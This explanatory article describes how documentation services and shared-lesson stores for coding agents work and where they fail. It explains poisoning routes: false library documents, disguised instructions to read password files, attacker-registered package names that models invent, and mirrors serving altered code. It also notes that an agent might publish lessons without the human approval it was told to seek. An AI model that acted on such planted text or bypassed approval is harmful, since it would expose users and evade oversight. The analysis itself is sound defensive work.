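# Shared documentation and feedback for coding agents, and how they can be poisoned or mislead

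## Why coding agents need documentation from outside

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI, is a language model that reads files, writes code and runs commands in a loop to complete a programming task. Much of the code these agents write calls software that other people maintain, such as libraries, databases, payment services and other language models. That software keeps changing after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. Documentation services such as Context7 and Context Hub try to close this gap by storing programming documentation and delivering it to coding agents on request. Context Hub, Mozilla.ai's cq and Stack Overflow for Agents collect what agents learn as they work so that other agents can use it. In both cases, a program that can run commands on someone's computer acts on text that strangers wrote, and that text can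 be out of date, careless or malicious.

### Model, harness and context

An agent consists of a model and a harness. The model only produces text. The harness is the program around it, which gives the model tools, runs its commands and decides what needs the user's approval. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026) studied the source code of eleven coding agents and found a loop at the centre of every one. The harness sends the model the task, and the model replies with a request, such as to open a file or run the tests. The harness checks the request against its rules, carries it out if they allow it, adds the output to the model's input and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model makes no further requests or the harness reaches a limit.

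Harnesses differ greatly in their safety controls. Mini-SWE-Agent, the smallest of the eleven, has about 100 lines of Python and one tool, the command line. Its only safety controls are limits on cost and the number of steps. Codex CLI combines written rules, a second model that reviews requests for approval, and an operating-system sandbox that confines what a command can reach. The same false sentence in a document can therefore do more harm under one harness than another.

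The context is the text a model receives as input when it produces its next output. It includes the harness maker's instructions, the user's request, the files the agent has opened, the output of commands it has run, and any documents it has fetched. The only other information available to the model is what training stored in its weights.

### What training leaves out

In his March 2026 letter *Context for Coding Agents*, which announced Context Hub, DeepLearning.AI founder Andrew Ng described what happens when an agent has to rely on those weights. He asked Claude Opus 4.6 for code that calls OpenAI's model GPT-5.2. Claude used the older of OpenAI's two interfaces for this, chat completions, although OpenAI recommends the newer one, responses, which was by then a year old. (An interface, or API, is the set of calls that a piece of software offers to other programs, with their names and parameters.)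 Claude also had no information about Nano Banana, Google's image model of August 2025. Ng further complained that coding models make up parameters.

These two failures have different causes. Claude Opus 4.6 has a knowledge cutoff of May 2025. Nano Banana came out three months later, so the training data can't have included anything about it, and careful prompting could not make the model recall it. But if the responses interface was a year old in March 2026, it appeared about two months before the cutoff. Ng attributes that failure to the training data containing far more code for the old interface than for the new one.

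There is good evidence that models, including fairly recent ones, tend to favour old interfaces. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov et al., 2026) tested thirteen models on 29 versions of the Python libraries PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. The models had to complete calls in real code, identify functions from a description and recall parameter lists from memory. Accuracy stayed level from the oldest release to the newest on functions that were the same in every version, but fell towards the newest releases on functions that some release had added, changed or removed. Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5 to 10 points lower overall on the second group. Stating the required version in the prompt did not raise scores, but describing what the function does, without naming it, raised them by 10 to 20 points. The models had no tools and no time to reason. When three of them could reason at length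 about PyTorch, their scores rose, but the gap between the two groups of functions still widened from release to release.

In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 1,000 Stack Overflow questions and told them to note a version beside each library they imported. For all ten, the median version was older than the model's knowledge cutoff, by 9 to 31 months; for GPT-5.4 the lag was about 16 months. Wang and colleagues suggest that older releases appear in far more documentation and project files than recent ones, and so weigh more in training. Their test may overstate the lag somewhat. Three quarters of the questions date from 2020 to 2022, and for several models, including the one with the 31-month lag, the researchers got the cutoff date by asking the model.

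Models with later training cutoffs still have this problem. *Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions* (2026) covers three releases of Qiskit, a quantum computing library. GPT-5.4's training data extends past all three, but its code suited the requested release in only about 55% of attempts on average. Among models with equally recent data, scores on the middle release ranged from 21% to 51%. A model that has seen several versions of a library still has to pick the right idiom from their overlapping ones.

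Google found that its own models often write code with its outdated development kits. Schmid and McDonald (2026), in *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills*, gave Gemini models 117 prompts for code that uses Google's Gemini interface, and failed any answer that used one of the old kits. Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash passed 6.8% of the prompts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 28%. Schmid and McDonald then gave the models a skill, which is a small set of instructions that an agent loads when a task calls for it. This one pointed to the current documentation. The Decoder, in *Google's new Gemini API Agent Skill patches the knowledge gap*, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro then passed 96.6%. The test checked only which kit the code used, not whether the code worked.

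The remaining failure is invention, where the model produces a name that resembles real ones but refers to nothing. When Cipollone and colleagues had models recite parameter lists, 7 to 42% of the parameters had never appeared in any version of the library, depending on the library and model (some of these may be valid, because certain functions accept parameters that they do not list). Another 6 to 14% were real parameters from the wrong version. Wang and colleagues found that 11% of the version numbers in their models' import comments matched no published release. Models also invent whole packages. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) checked the package names in 199,840 answers from five models against the live registries and found that 3.6 to 5.0% of package mentions referred to packages that did not exist when the model wrote the answer.

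Earlier models did worse on some of these measures. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a rate of 25 to 38% for calls that library maintainers had already marked as obsolete. The paper's own experiment gave older, mostly small models, such as CodeLlama and GPT-4o-mini, a short notice of an interface change in the prompt. Among the answers that adopted the change, 43% ran, rising to 66% when the full documentation was added. Even with the correct information in the prompt, the models still produced outdated usage and made-up parameters. The Gemini result suggests that stronger models make better use of the information they receive. The newest model in all these figures is GPT-5.5, from April 2026, and the gaps may have changed since.

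An agent can look things up, and many errors appear as soon as the code runs. But Cipollone and colleagues note that an agent consults documentation when it recognises a gap in its knowledge, and an outdated call that still works gives it no reason to suspect one. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (Gao and Chen, 2026) reports behaviour consistent with this. Across 557 real coding sessions, API references made up 1.3% of the agents' interactions with documentation, and only 7.5% of the interactions followed a failure. The study tracked files inside the project and a handful of calls to documentation tools, so it missed whatever the agents read on websites. Even so, a user who wants an agent to work from current documentation is wise to arrange for it.

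### How outside material reaches an agent

An agent takes in code from outside when it installs a dependency, a software package that a project needs. Developers and agents usually install dependencies by name, with a one-line command, from a public registry (PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript). The package manager downloads and installs whatever the registry holds under that name, along with any other packages it requires. A package can run code during installation, before the project uses it. Anyone with an email address can publish on either registry, and Churilov notes that neither reviews first-time uploads. An agent that installs a package named in a document may therefore run code from whoever published under that name, which is why names that models invent attract attackers.

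The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting a harness to outside servers that offer tools and documents. It "standardizes how tools are described and invoked" (*Beyond Plain MCP*, 2026). A server supplies a list of its tools, each with a description in ordinary language and the inputs it needs. The harness passes these descriptions to the model. When the model requests a call, the harness forwards it to the server and puts the answer into the context. Eight of the eleven agents that Barbaste and colleagues studied support the protocol. Servers can also provide documentation. *Improve coding agents' performance with Gemini API Docs MCP* (Nguyen, 2026) presents a Google server that gives agents the current Gemini documentation. Both the tool descriptions and the answers are outside text that the server's operator controls.

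Coding agents read a project instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, at the start of every session in a project. Developers use it to record how to build and test the software and which conventions the code follows. According to *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026), Claude Code inserts this file into a user message before the task, with a preamble telling the model to follow it exactly, and Codex CLI uses a similar message without the emphatic wording. The project's code, by contrast, reaches the model as the output of a file-reading tool. A line in the instruction file therefore has the authority of a user's order in every later session, regardless of who wrote it.

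Indirect prompt injection occurs when material that an agent reads contains hidden instructions and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. This is possible because instructions and data both reach the model as text. To counter it, model makers train models to rank instructions from the harness and the user above text that comes back from tools. This ranking helps when the instructions conflict, but often they don't. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) reports that agents carried out the next steps suggested in error messages written for human programmers, though nobody had told them to. Programming documentation consists largely of such steps, including what to install and what to run, so an agent that refused every instruction in a document would gain little from reading it.

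### Mistakes, falsehoods and disguised instructions

Content that reaches an agent can be wrong by mistake, because the software has changed or the author misunderstood it. Xu and Wu tested this with 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and the existing code used another. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the contradiction in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file, and the project's own tests then failed in 17 of those 20. Other mistakes do much less damage. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026), agents that followed outdated commands or procedures recovered in 130 of 133 encounters, and they fixed the bug in nearly every run. A likely reason for the difference is that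 an agent can easily see when a test command runs no tests, while code in an outdated style still runs without errors.

Content can also be deliberately false. An attacker who wants an agent to install a particular package, choose a weak setting or call a server the attacker controls can write a document that presents this as how the software works. The agent relies on it for the same reason it relies on honest documentation. A defence that looks for injected commands can miss the attack, because the document may contain only false claims about a library. Tests may not catch it either, since the resulting code can do everything the user asked for as well as what the attacker wanted.

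The content can also be an instruction, presented as information, to do something outside the task, such as reading a file of passwords. This works if the agent mistakes text in a document for a request from its user. The instruction has nothing to do with how the library works, and the rest of the document may be accurate, so checking the technical claims against the library would find no errors.

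Readers cannot always tell from the wording alone which of these they are looking at. A page that recommends a package nobody has published looks the same whether a model made up the name or an attacker put it there and plans to register it later. To tell the cases apart, readers need to know who wrote the line, what source it came from, and what has changed since.

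## How documentation services deliver a document to an agent

Coding agents also read text from other sources, which differ from documentation services in who can write the text and how the agent receives it. A web search returns any matching page, by any author and about any version, so the agent must work out which page is current. A documentation service keeps a limited collection, gives each library an identifier and tries to match documents to releases. Its text is about other people's software, often by authors the user has never heard of, whereas retrieval over a private codebase searches files that only people with permission to change the project can write. A project instruction file has the authority of a user's message in every session, but a fetched document arrives as tool output for the current task.

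The two can work together, because agents don't reliably fetch documents on their own. *Context7 Platform*, the README of Upstash's Context7 project, offers a rule that users can paste into CLAUDE.md so that the agent consults Context7 for library documentation and setup steps without being asked. In *Context for Coding Agents*, Ng recommends a skill that makes the agent use Context Hub automatically, and ideally a reminder in the prompt as well. With such a rule, outside text enters the agent's context without anyone deciding each time.

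### From a pull request to the agent's context

Context Hub keeps its content as plain text files in a public GitHub repository, and anyone may propose an addition, according to the project's README as copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Context Hub*. To add a document on OpenAI's chat interface, for example, a contributor creates a folder named openai and, inside it, a file called DOC.md, with a header followed by explanation and sample code. Context Hub's *Content Guide* requires the header to give a name, a short description, the programming language, the package version covered, a revision number, the last revision date and a trust level. The trust level is *official* for the library's author, *maintainer* for the Context Hub team and *community* for everyone else.

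The contributor types this label and chooses the folder name, which becomes the first half of the document's identifier. Context Hub's *Design Document* compares these identifiers to npm's scopes, which also put an owner's name before a package's. However, only the account that holds an npm scope can publish under it, and a folder in a shared repository has no such owner. A sample entry in the design document has the identifier openai/chat-api and the label *maintainer*, so by the document's definitions, the Context Hub team wrote the entry, not OpenAI.

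The contributor then opens a pull request, a proposal that takes effect when someone with the necessary rights merges it into the repository. This is the main chance for a person to read the document before agents do. Context Hub's published contribution rules call for a clear structure, explicit parameter names, practical code examples and a main file of under 500 lines. They don't name a reviewer, require anyone to run the sample code, or explain how the project confirms that a contributor who marks a document *official* speaks for the library's owner. Reviewers may well check these things anyway, and a later section describes an audit of the documents that came through this process. Since the repository is public, users can also read the documents their agents will use.

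After the merge, a program called `chub build` assembles the collection. It reads the documents' headers, writes an index of all the documents and copies the files to an output folder. It requires a name, a description, a language and a version, and reports an error if two documents have the same identifier. If the trust level is missing, it only issues a warning and assumes *community*. The checks described in the design document don't cover the text below the header. Authors with many documents can supply their own index, which the build uses as is. When a library has documents for several versions, agents get the one with the highest version number by default, so a version number mistyped too high can make agents receive the wrong document.

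The output goes to a content delivery network, a group of servers that distribute copies of files. On the user's machine, a command-line program called `chub` downloads and stores the index, which is about 100 kilobytes. The sample configuration refreshes the index every 24 hours. The program also stores the documents it fetches and checks those copies first, so corrections may reach users late. It saves a hash of the index, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the index does, but the design document mentions no signature that would tie a document to its author or reviewer.

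Copies also circulate outside this route, including on an unofficial mirror of the repository. In the mirror's copy of Context Hub's contribution rules, the command for downloading the code uses the mirror's address instead of GitHub's. The mirror probably replaces every GitHub address automatically, but a developer or agent who runs the command gets the code from whoever operates the mirror.

When a task calls for documentation, the agent runs `chub search openai`, chooses an entry from the results and runs `chub get openai/chat --lang py`. The search runs on the user's machine and compares the query with identifiers, names, descriptions and tags. The `get` command prints the main file and any note the agent saved about it earlier, and the harness adds this output to the context like any other command's output. Agents can also reach the collection through an MCP server. Docs.rs' *chub-cli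 0.1.7*, the README of an independent rewrite of the client, describes a server that gives the model tools for searching and fetching.

The documentation of one interface can run to 50,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read text) or more. Authors therefore put the common cases in the main file and the details in separate reference files, which the agent has to request. This saves space in the context, but the agent may never learn that the details exist. A tutorial on freeCodeCamp, a site that teaches programming, demonstrates this problem with a small imitation of Context Hub. Its basic search looked only at the main entries, so a search for *rrf*, the abbreviation for a method of merging search results, found nothing, although the collection had a reference file with that name.

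When a document reaches the context, the agent has little evidence of where it came from. The index lists the document's identifier, trust level, version and date of last update, most of which the contributor supplied. The name of the person who merged the document and the changes since the previous revision are on GitHub but not in the index. Users can configure `chub` to use only *official* and *maintainer* documents, which is meant to let a company control what its agents read. The filter relies on the trust level in the index, so it protects users only if the reviewer checked that the level was accurate.

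Context Hub delivers skills the same way. A user can install a skill in the folder where the harness looks for skills, and it stays available in later sessions. A skill can therefore influence an agent for longer than a document that the agent reads once. One sample skill in the design document includes a setup shell script, which a full download copies along with the text. In March 2026, the project's README, as copied by Ecosyste.ms, still listed skills as planned content, although `chub` could already fetch them.

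The service is young. The Batch (2026), DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, announced it on 6 March 2026. A week later, in *Let's Help Agents Share Their Work*, Ng reported more than 5,000 GitHub stars and the first documents from the community. Ecosyste.ms recorded 10,636 stars and 95 open issues on 20 March, and SourcePulse's *context-hub* later showed 13,555 stars. Stars are bookmarks, so these counts don't measure how many agents use the service. The program agents would run to use it is at version 0.1.4 and has a single maintainer on npm, according to DepScope's *@aisuite/chub*, a page that rates software packages.

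### Context7 and its two tools

Upstash's Context7 collects existing documentation, whereas Context Hub asks people to write it. Community members register libraries, and Upstash's software crawls and parses the libraries' documentation. Anthropic, which lists Context7 as a plugin for its products, describes the material as coming straight from source repositories. If so, the author of a passage is usually someone who can change the library's own documentation. Using existing documentation also avoids a weakness of Context Hub, where somebody has to keep a second document up to date with the software.

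Upstash warns in its README that it cannot guarantee the accuracy, completeness or security of the documentation it collects, and that the listed projects belong to their owners. A user who sees something suspicious can press a report button on the project's page, and Upstash promises to review it promptly. This review happens after publication, so agents may already have read the text. Upstash has published the code of the MCP server, but the crawler, the parser and the system behind them are private, so nobody outside the company can trace a sentence from a repository to the answer an agent receives.

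The agent reaches this material through two tools. It first calls `resolve-library-id` with the name of a library and the user's question, and gets back matching libraries with identifiers such as /vercel/next.js. Glama's directory page for the server, *Context7 MCP*, says the matches are ranked by name, relevance of the description, amount of documentation, reputation and a benchmark score. The agent then sends its chosen identifier and the question to `query-docs`, which returns documentation and code examples. The tools allow three calls per question. A user who already knows the identifier can write it in the prompt, which saves a call and prevents the agent from choosing a library with a similar name. Users who don't want an MCP server can have their agent run the same two steps as commands.

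Both tools are read-only, but this restricts only the server. An agent with permission to run commands can still install whatever the returned text recommends, which is why the Context7 flaw described in a later section matters. The identifier shows which organisation and project a passage belongs to, and reputation influences which library comes first, but neither shows who wrote the passage or when it last changed.

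Context7 appears to have far more users than Context Hub. Anthropic's plugin page shows 417,801 installs, and an undated entry at Ecosyste.ms lists 41,165 GitHub stars for the project. Upstash's README doesn't state how many libraries the index covers.

### Documents compiled from specifications

LAP compiles its documents from official interface specifications instead of having people write them. These specifications are machine-readable files in which a provider lists the operations of its service, with the names and types of their parameters. Every call in the document therefore comes from the provider, and outside contributors can't add text. Errors can still come from an outdated specification or from the compiler. Specifications also usually allow free-text descriptions, and an agent may obey instructions in any that the compiler keeps.

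The tradeoff is that LAP omits most of what a specification leaves out, including advice. Both of the OpenAI interfaces in Ng's example are valid, so an agent could not learn from a list of valid calls which one OpenAI recommends. Similarly, a sample note in Context Hub's README says that code verifying messages from Stripe, the payment company, needs the raw message body. This requirement applies to the program receiving the message, so a list of Stripe's own operations might well omit it. Many libraries that run inside the user's program, such as NumPy, have no such specification for LAP to compile.

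An experiment with a different tool shows how much such an omission can matter. In *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, Arman and Molybog (2026) built a small access-control program that applied its rules in the order they arrived. It was meant to apply them by priority, with a refusal overriding a permission of equal rank, but the code did not show this. They asked a weak model to add a function that followed the intended rule. When the model was given a correct description of what the program did, generated from the code by a tool called OpenWiki, it failed in all four attempts, as it did with no documentation. When the description stated the intended rule, it succeeded in all four. Neither OpenWiki nor LAP, which works from specifications, can recover an intention missing from its source.

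### Do agents read documentation, and does it help?

Gao and Chen recorded 3,033 interactions between agents and documentation. Instruction files and the agents' own working notes, such as plans and logs, made up 60.5% of them. API references, the kind of text that Context7 and Context Hub supply, made up only 1.3%, or 2.3% when interactions in which agents were writing documentation are excluded. When a test, build or tool failed, agents turned to documentation first in 5.4% of cases. They were much more likely to read the code or try again.

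These figures are weak evidence about the use of documentation services, because the study captured only 16 calls to documentation tools. The sessions also came from volunteers, most of whom used the same agent.

Agents also seldom checked what they had read. Gao and Chen found no case in which an agent explicitly compared its code with a document. In the three actions after consulting documentation, agents ran a test 0.5% of the time, against 2.2% at other points in the same sessions. The difference remained when the researchers controlled for the stage of the work. Most of the documents were instruction files and notes, so the pattern may not hold for API references. If it does, an error in a fetched document would often go undetected for the next few steps.

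In Arman and Molybog's experiments, how much documentation helped an agent depended almost entirely on what else the agent could see. They took eleven source files from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports, removed each file and asked a Gemini model to recreate it with the bug fixed. With only the bug report, the model's code passed an average of 8% of the tests. A description of the missing file raised this to 21% when it came from an ordinary prompt, and to 71% when it came from a prompt they had optimised for completeness.

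The benefit disappeared when the source code was present. On 58 tasks from another benchmark, the model resolved 33 with the bug report alone and 29 when it also had a description of about eighty words, a difference small enough to be chance. In a separate test of 15 tasks with a stronger model, full-length descriptions cut the number resolved from nine to four. Arman and Molybog suggest that a complete account of a file leads the agent to rewrite it when a small repair would do. They think a description helps when it contains information that is missing from the code the agent can already see.

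These descriptions all covered the project's own files, so applying the finding to outside software takes some inference. A web service such as Stripe's runs on the provider's computers, where the agent can't read the code. This is close to the case of the missing file, so documentation should help a good deal. With an installed library, the agent could read the source on the user's disk instead, but that may take many tokens. In one experiment with a 1,402-line file, the agent passed all but one of the tests on every attempt without a description. With a description, it succeeded all three times and used fewer tokens than loading the file would have taken.

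Arman and Molybog also found that completeness mattered far more than length. When a task required five settings that the model could learn only from the description, it recovered exactly as many as the description contained. A 38-word description worked as well as a 664-word one with the same facts. This matters for Context Hub, whose main file covers the common cases. An agent with an unusual problem gets no help unless it also requests the right reference.

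The best direct evidence that current API documentation improves code remains Google's test of its Gemini skill, which covered only the choice of development kit. Google wrote both the documentation and the test. According to their READMEs, Context7 puts an end to invented interfaces and Context Hub gives a "higher chance of code working", but neither README includes a comparison of agents with and without the service.

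The tutorial on freeCodeCamp includes a benchmark of search in the author's imitation of Context Hub. The basic search ranked the right entry first for a third of the queries, and the author's improved version did so for all of them. The author chose the queries to expose known failures and describes the set as intentionally small. The tutorial does not test whether an agent that finds the right document then writes working code.

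## What agents give back: private notes, feedback and shared lessons

An agent that works from a document sometimes learns something the document lacks. Suppose a user asks for code that receives payment notices from Stripe. Stripe signs each notice so that the receiving program can tell real notices from forged ones. The agent follows the documentation, but its code rejects every notice. After several attempts, it finds the problem that Context Hub's sample note warns about. The signature check needs the raw message, but the user's web framework had already converted it into a data structure. The documentation left out the need to keep the raw message until the check is done.

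The agent can record this as an annotation, feedback or a shared lesson, and the choice determines who else learns of it. An annotation is a note an agent attaches to a document for its own later use. Context Hub stores annotations on the user's machine, so other users' agents still get the incomplete document and may repeat the same failed attempts.

Feedback is a rating or comment that an agent sends to the people who maintain a document. In this case the agent might vote the Stripe document down. The maintainer would learn from a down vote alone that something was wrong, but not what. Other agents get the same document until a maintainer reads the feedback, works out what is missing and publishes a correction.

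A shared lesson is one agent's finding, stored by a service so that other users' agents can retrieve it. For example, one agent writes that code handling Stripe notices must keep the raw text, and another user's agent that searches for advice on those notices receives the same words. The original document doesn't change. Some services have a person approve the lesson before sharing it, but nobody rewrites it from an independent source, as a documentation maintainer might.

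### Ng's proposal and what Context Hub built

When Ng announced Context Hub in *Context for Coding Agents*, an agent could already save notes for itself. He planned to let agents share their discoveries about a tool with each other, but had not yet built this. A week later, in *Let's Help Agents Share Their Work*, he asked whether coding agents should have their own Stack Overflow, the website where programmers ask questions, answer them and vote on the answers.

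One of Ng's precedents was Stack Overflow, which had served programmers well and become a rich source of training data, though many developers now ask language models instead. The other was Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that had grown quickly and that Meta had just bought. Ng found the agents' speculation about their "souls" only mildly entertaining, but thought a network for agents could be useful if it covered practical matters. An agent that tries out a document may notice a bug, a gap or a better way to call the interface. Its report would help the people who update the document, and perhaps one day agents that update it themselves.

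The comparison with Stack Overflow overstates what this plan offers. Stack Overflow users read each other's answers, whereas Ng's agents would mostly report to maintainers, who would improve the documents that other agents read. This is slower, but it lets maintainers check a claim before it spreads. Their workload would depend on how often agents' reports are correct, and Ng gave no figures on that.

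In March 2026 the feedback feature was still at an early stage. It was on by default, and users had to add a line to a configuration file to opt out. Context Hub had grown in a week from under 100 documents to almost 1,000, and Ng expected agents' feedback to keep refining the documents.

By June 2026, agents using Context Hub could attach, list and clear notes on documents and send the maintainers up or down votes, according to a copy of the project's README at Ecosyste.ms. None of the commands in the README's summary lets an agent read another user's notes, which suggests that notes were private and agents could not yet exchange lessons through Context Hub.

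### How cq stores a lesson

Mozilla.ai, the AI company that Mozilla founded, designed cq to provide the direct exchange that Context Hub lacked. In March, Wilson (2026) proposed it in *Shared Agent Knowledge Commons* as an open standard that would work with any model or harness. The name comes from *colloquy* and CQ, the radio call that invites any station to respond.

A user installs cq in a coding agent together with a skill that tells the agent when to use it. The agent should query the store before it starts unfamiliar work or retries after an error. If it discovers something that would save another agent time, such as undocumented behaviour or a fix that took several attempts, it should propose a lesson. It can also confirm a lesson that worked or flag a bad one. At the end of a session, the user can ask the agent to look for lessons it missed, and then approve or reject each candidate.

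cq calls a shared lesson a knowledge unit. Mozilla.ai defines its format in *Schema*, and the Stripe finding would fit it roughly as follows.

| Field | What it holds | In the Stripe example |
|---|---|---|
| Domains | 1 to 16 subject tags | payments, stripe, webhooks |
| Summary | What happened | Signature check rejects genuine notices |
| Detail | Why it matters | The framework converts the message before the check |
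| Action | What to do | Keep the raw text until the check is over |
| Context | Languages, frameworks and a general pattern | The user's language and web framework |
| Evidence | Confidence, number of confirmations, dates first observed and last confirmed | Confidence 0.5 |
| Tier | Local, private or public | Local |
| Creator | Text identifying the agent or user | Optional |
| Flags | Reports that the unit is stale, incorrect or a duplicate | None yet |

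A unit needs only an identifier, the domains, and the summary, detail and action. The creator's name is optional, and there is no separate field for a source, a test result or the code that failed. Wilson wanted agents to receive guidance they could act on, so the action field holds instructions, up to 2,000 characters long. An agent that uses cq as intended therefore takes instructions from text that another agent wrote.

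A new unit starts with a confidence of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each confirmation adds 0.1 and each flag subtracts 0.15, so five confirmations and no flags bring a unit to the maximum. A confirmation request contains only the unit's identifier, with no account of what the confirming agent tried. An agent that flags a unit can explain why, but the server stores the explanation without returning it to querying agents.

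Confidence also affects which lessons an agent sees first. The Commonplace project, which maintains a knowledge base for agents and people, examined one revision of *cq*'s code and found that it ranks results by multiplying each unit's relevance by its confidence. Relevance depends mostly on how many subject tags the query and the unit share, with smaller weights for language, framework and pattern. A unit with five confirmations therefore ranks equally with an unconfirmed unit that is twice as relevant.

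### From one machine to the public

Wilson's plan has three tiers. The local tier belongs to one agent or user. The organisation's tier holds lessons for colleagues, for example that the company's database needs a timeout of 30 seconds instead of five. The public tier, or Global Commons, is for facts that apply everywhere. Wilson's example is that a particular release of Three.js, a graphics library, lacks a shape that programmers might expect.

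A company's reviewers would remove anything specific to the company from a lesson before nominating it for the public tier. An individual could nominate a local lesson directly. Human reviewers would then decide whether to publish each nomination, and could combine several into one. For example, if three organisations each reported that Stripe sends some notices more than once, a reviewer could merge their reports into a general rule to record each notice's identifier and ignore repeats. The original lessons would stay in use where they came from, whatever the reviewers decided.

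The code that Commonplace examined implemented only part of this design. It included the approval step for teams, in which the server marked a new unit as pending and returned only approved units to agents that queried it. Mozilla.ai's *Architecture* also describes filters that check each proposal for personal data and hidden instructions, and a system for verifying contributors' identities. Commonplace found that the code for proposing and querying lessons called neither the filters nor the identity system. Mozilla.ai may have connected them in a later revision.

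The published format also omits parts of the design. The sample unit in *Architecture* records how many organisations contributed, who approved each promotion and when confidence in the lesson should drop unless somebody reconfirms it. Version 0.3.1 of the schema has no standard fields for any of these. A server can separately record who reviewed a unit, but the unit itself identifies only its creator, in optional text.

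According to *Architecture*, local data stays on the machine unless somebody explicitly promotes it. But Mozilla.ai explains in its *Introduction* to the software that once a user has connected cq to a remote server, the program automatically sends local units there when it starts. Although other agents can't see them until a reviewer approves them, the server's operator already has the text by then.

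Mozilla.ai later opened a hosted service, which it announced in *cq exchange*. The service had launched by 22 May 2026, when a copy of the announcement appeared on *Show HN*, a page for new projects. Users get a private store that their agents can reach from any machine, and they can accept or reject their agents' lessons in a browser. Their agents can also read the Global Commons. At launch, Mozilla.ai filled the commons with lessons it had curated, and nobody outside the company could nominate or add one.

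In the latest documentation, *Introduction* still describes the commons as "currently seeded by Mozilla.ai" and lists community nominations and spaces for organisations as future work. An agent that reads the commons today gets text selected by one company, much as it would from a documentation service. Teams can share lessons among their own agents by running a cq server, but agents from unrelated teams cannot yet exchange lessons through the public store.

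### Stack Overflow for Agents

Stack Overflow opened a beta of its own service for agents in June 2026, after Ng's letter and the first release of cq. It accepts three types of post. A Question describes a problem that the existing posts don't solve, along with what the agent tried and where it got stuck. A TIL, short for "today I learned", records a debugging effort, including the fault, its root cause and the fix. The Stripe finding would be a TIL. A Blueprint is a reusable design for a kind of system, with its tradeoffs and the conditions under which it breaks. Stack Overflow sets the highest standard for Blueprints because a bad one could mislead every agent that builds such a system.

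An agent is supposed to search the posts before working on a problem. If it finds no answer but solves the problem itself, it drafts a post. Agents and developers who later try the same thing report whether the advice worked, what they had to change and under what conditions. These reports can carry far more information than a confirmation in cq. For example, a second agent could add that the Stripe fix worked in one web framework but needed a different setting in another. The service groups these reports with the original post and lets the reading agent decide which one fits its case, instead of choosing a single correct answer.

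Reputation comes from verifying other posts rather than writing new ones. Stack Overflow argues that language models have made plausible answers easy to produce, but finding out which of them work still takes effort. A person must also claim each agent by signing in with a Stack Overflow account, which ties the agent's record to that person's reputation. The company can then hold that person responsible for a bad post, though the sign-in doesn't show that they read it.

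Stack Overflow says people approve what agents publish on the service, but the approval step it describes depends on the agent following an instruction. The skill file "instructs the agent to surface the draft" to the person directing it before publishing. An agent that forgot or misread this instruction, or received contrary ones, could try to publish anyway, and the announcement mentions no check on the server that would stop it.

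InfoQ's *AI Coding Agents Get a Stack Overflow of Their Own* goes further. Based on beta documentation and secondary accounts, it reports that posts must be reviewed and approved before publication and that agents have no direct write access. This may be accurate, but InfoQ doesn't explain what would reject an unapproved post. It could be a button that only a signed-in person can press, or a harness that blocks the agent's request until its user agrees. Without evidence of such a mechanism in the service, the safest reading is that Stack Overflow asks agents to seek approval and may or may not enforce it. On a cq team server, by comparison, an agent's proposal stays hidden even if the agent ignores every instruction about review.

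Stack Overflow also promotes the service to AI companies as a source of real failures and fixes for training and evaluating models. A lesson used this way could influence a model that never searches the site, and correcting the post would not remove the lesson from a model already trained on it.

### Shared memory inside a company

SAP, the business software company, has gone further in automating the collection of lessons, but only among its own staff. *Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* (Dhanyamraju and Raghav, 2026) describes a system that several SAP teams use. Companies particularly need such a system because their internal programming languages and platforms may not appear in any public training data.

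Dhanyamraju and Raghav criticise cq for relying on agents to recognise a useful lesson and call a tool to record it. An agent's immediate aim is to finish its task, so many lessons may never reach the store. They also argue that human review becomes difficult across a large organisation, and that a general store does not deliver lessons when agents need them, while they edit, test or debug.

The system starts from notes the agent keeps in designated files. When the agent finishes its task, a script compares these files with an earlier copy, extracts the changes and a few surrounding lines, and prompts the user for permission to send them. If the user agrees, a series of language model calls turns the changes into questions and answers, screens them for security and privacy problems, and checks for duplicates. Colleagues' agents can then retrieve the result without anyone else having to approve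 it.

This removes a step from cq's procedure but still depends on the agent. Dhanyamraju and Raghav acknowledge that someone must still instruct the agent to write useful lessons in those files, and that the system misses anything the agent leaves out. It also checks less than a careful human reviewer could. The models that rewrite a lesson did not solve the original problem and do not test the advice, so a wrong lesson can pass if nothing about it looks suspicious. The developers ran the security screen three times on each of 56 synthetic cases, and it rejected, removed or qualified all unsafe content. However, they wrote the cases themselves and included no attacks that adapt to the screen.

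Each lesson has a trust score from 0 to 10. A working example adds two points, and stating caveats and being recently created add one each. Agents' votes contribute up to four points and people's votes up to two. The system adjusts both sets of votes with the formula B = (vR + mC)/(v + m), where *v* is the number of votes, *R* the share that are favourable, *C* a starting value of 0.5 and *m* the weight given to *C*. The weight is 10 for agents' votes and 3 for people's, so a few votes move the score only slightly.

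In the developers' example, a recent lesson with an example and caveats starts with a score of 7.0. Three favourable votes from agents and one from a person raise it to about 7.7. In cq, four confirmations would raise a unit from 0.5 to 0.9, most of the way to the maximum. A few early voters would therefore have much less influence on SAP's scores than on cq's. Dhanyamraju and Raghav have not tested whether higher-scoring lessons lead to better code.

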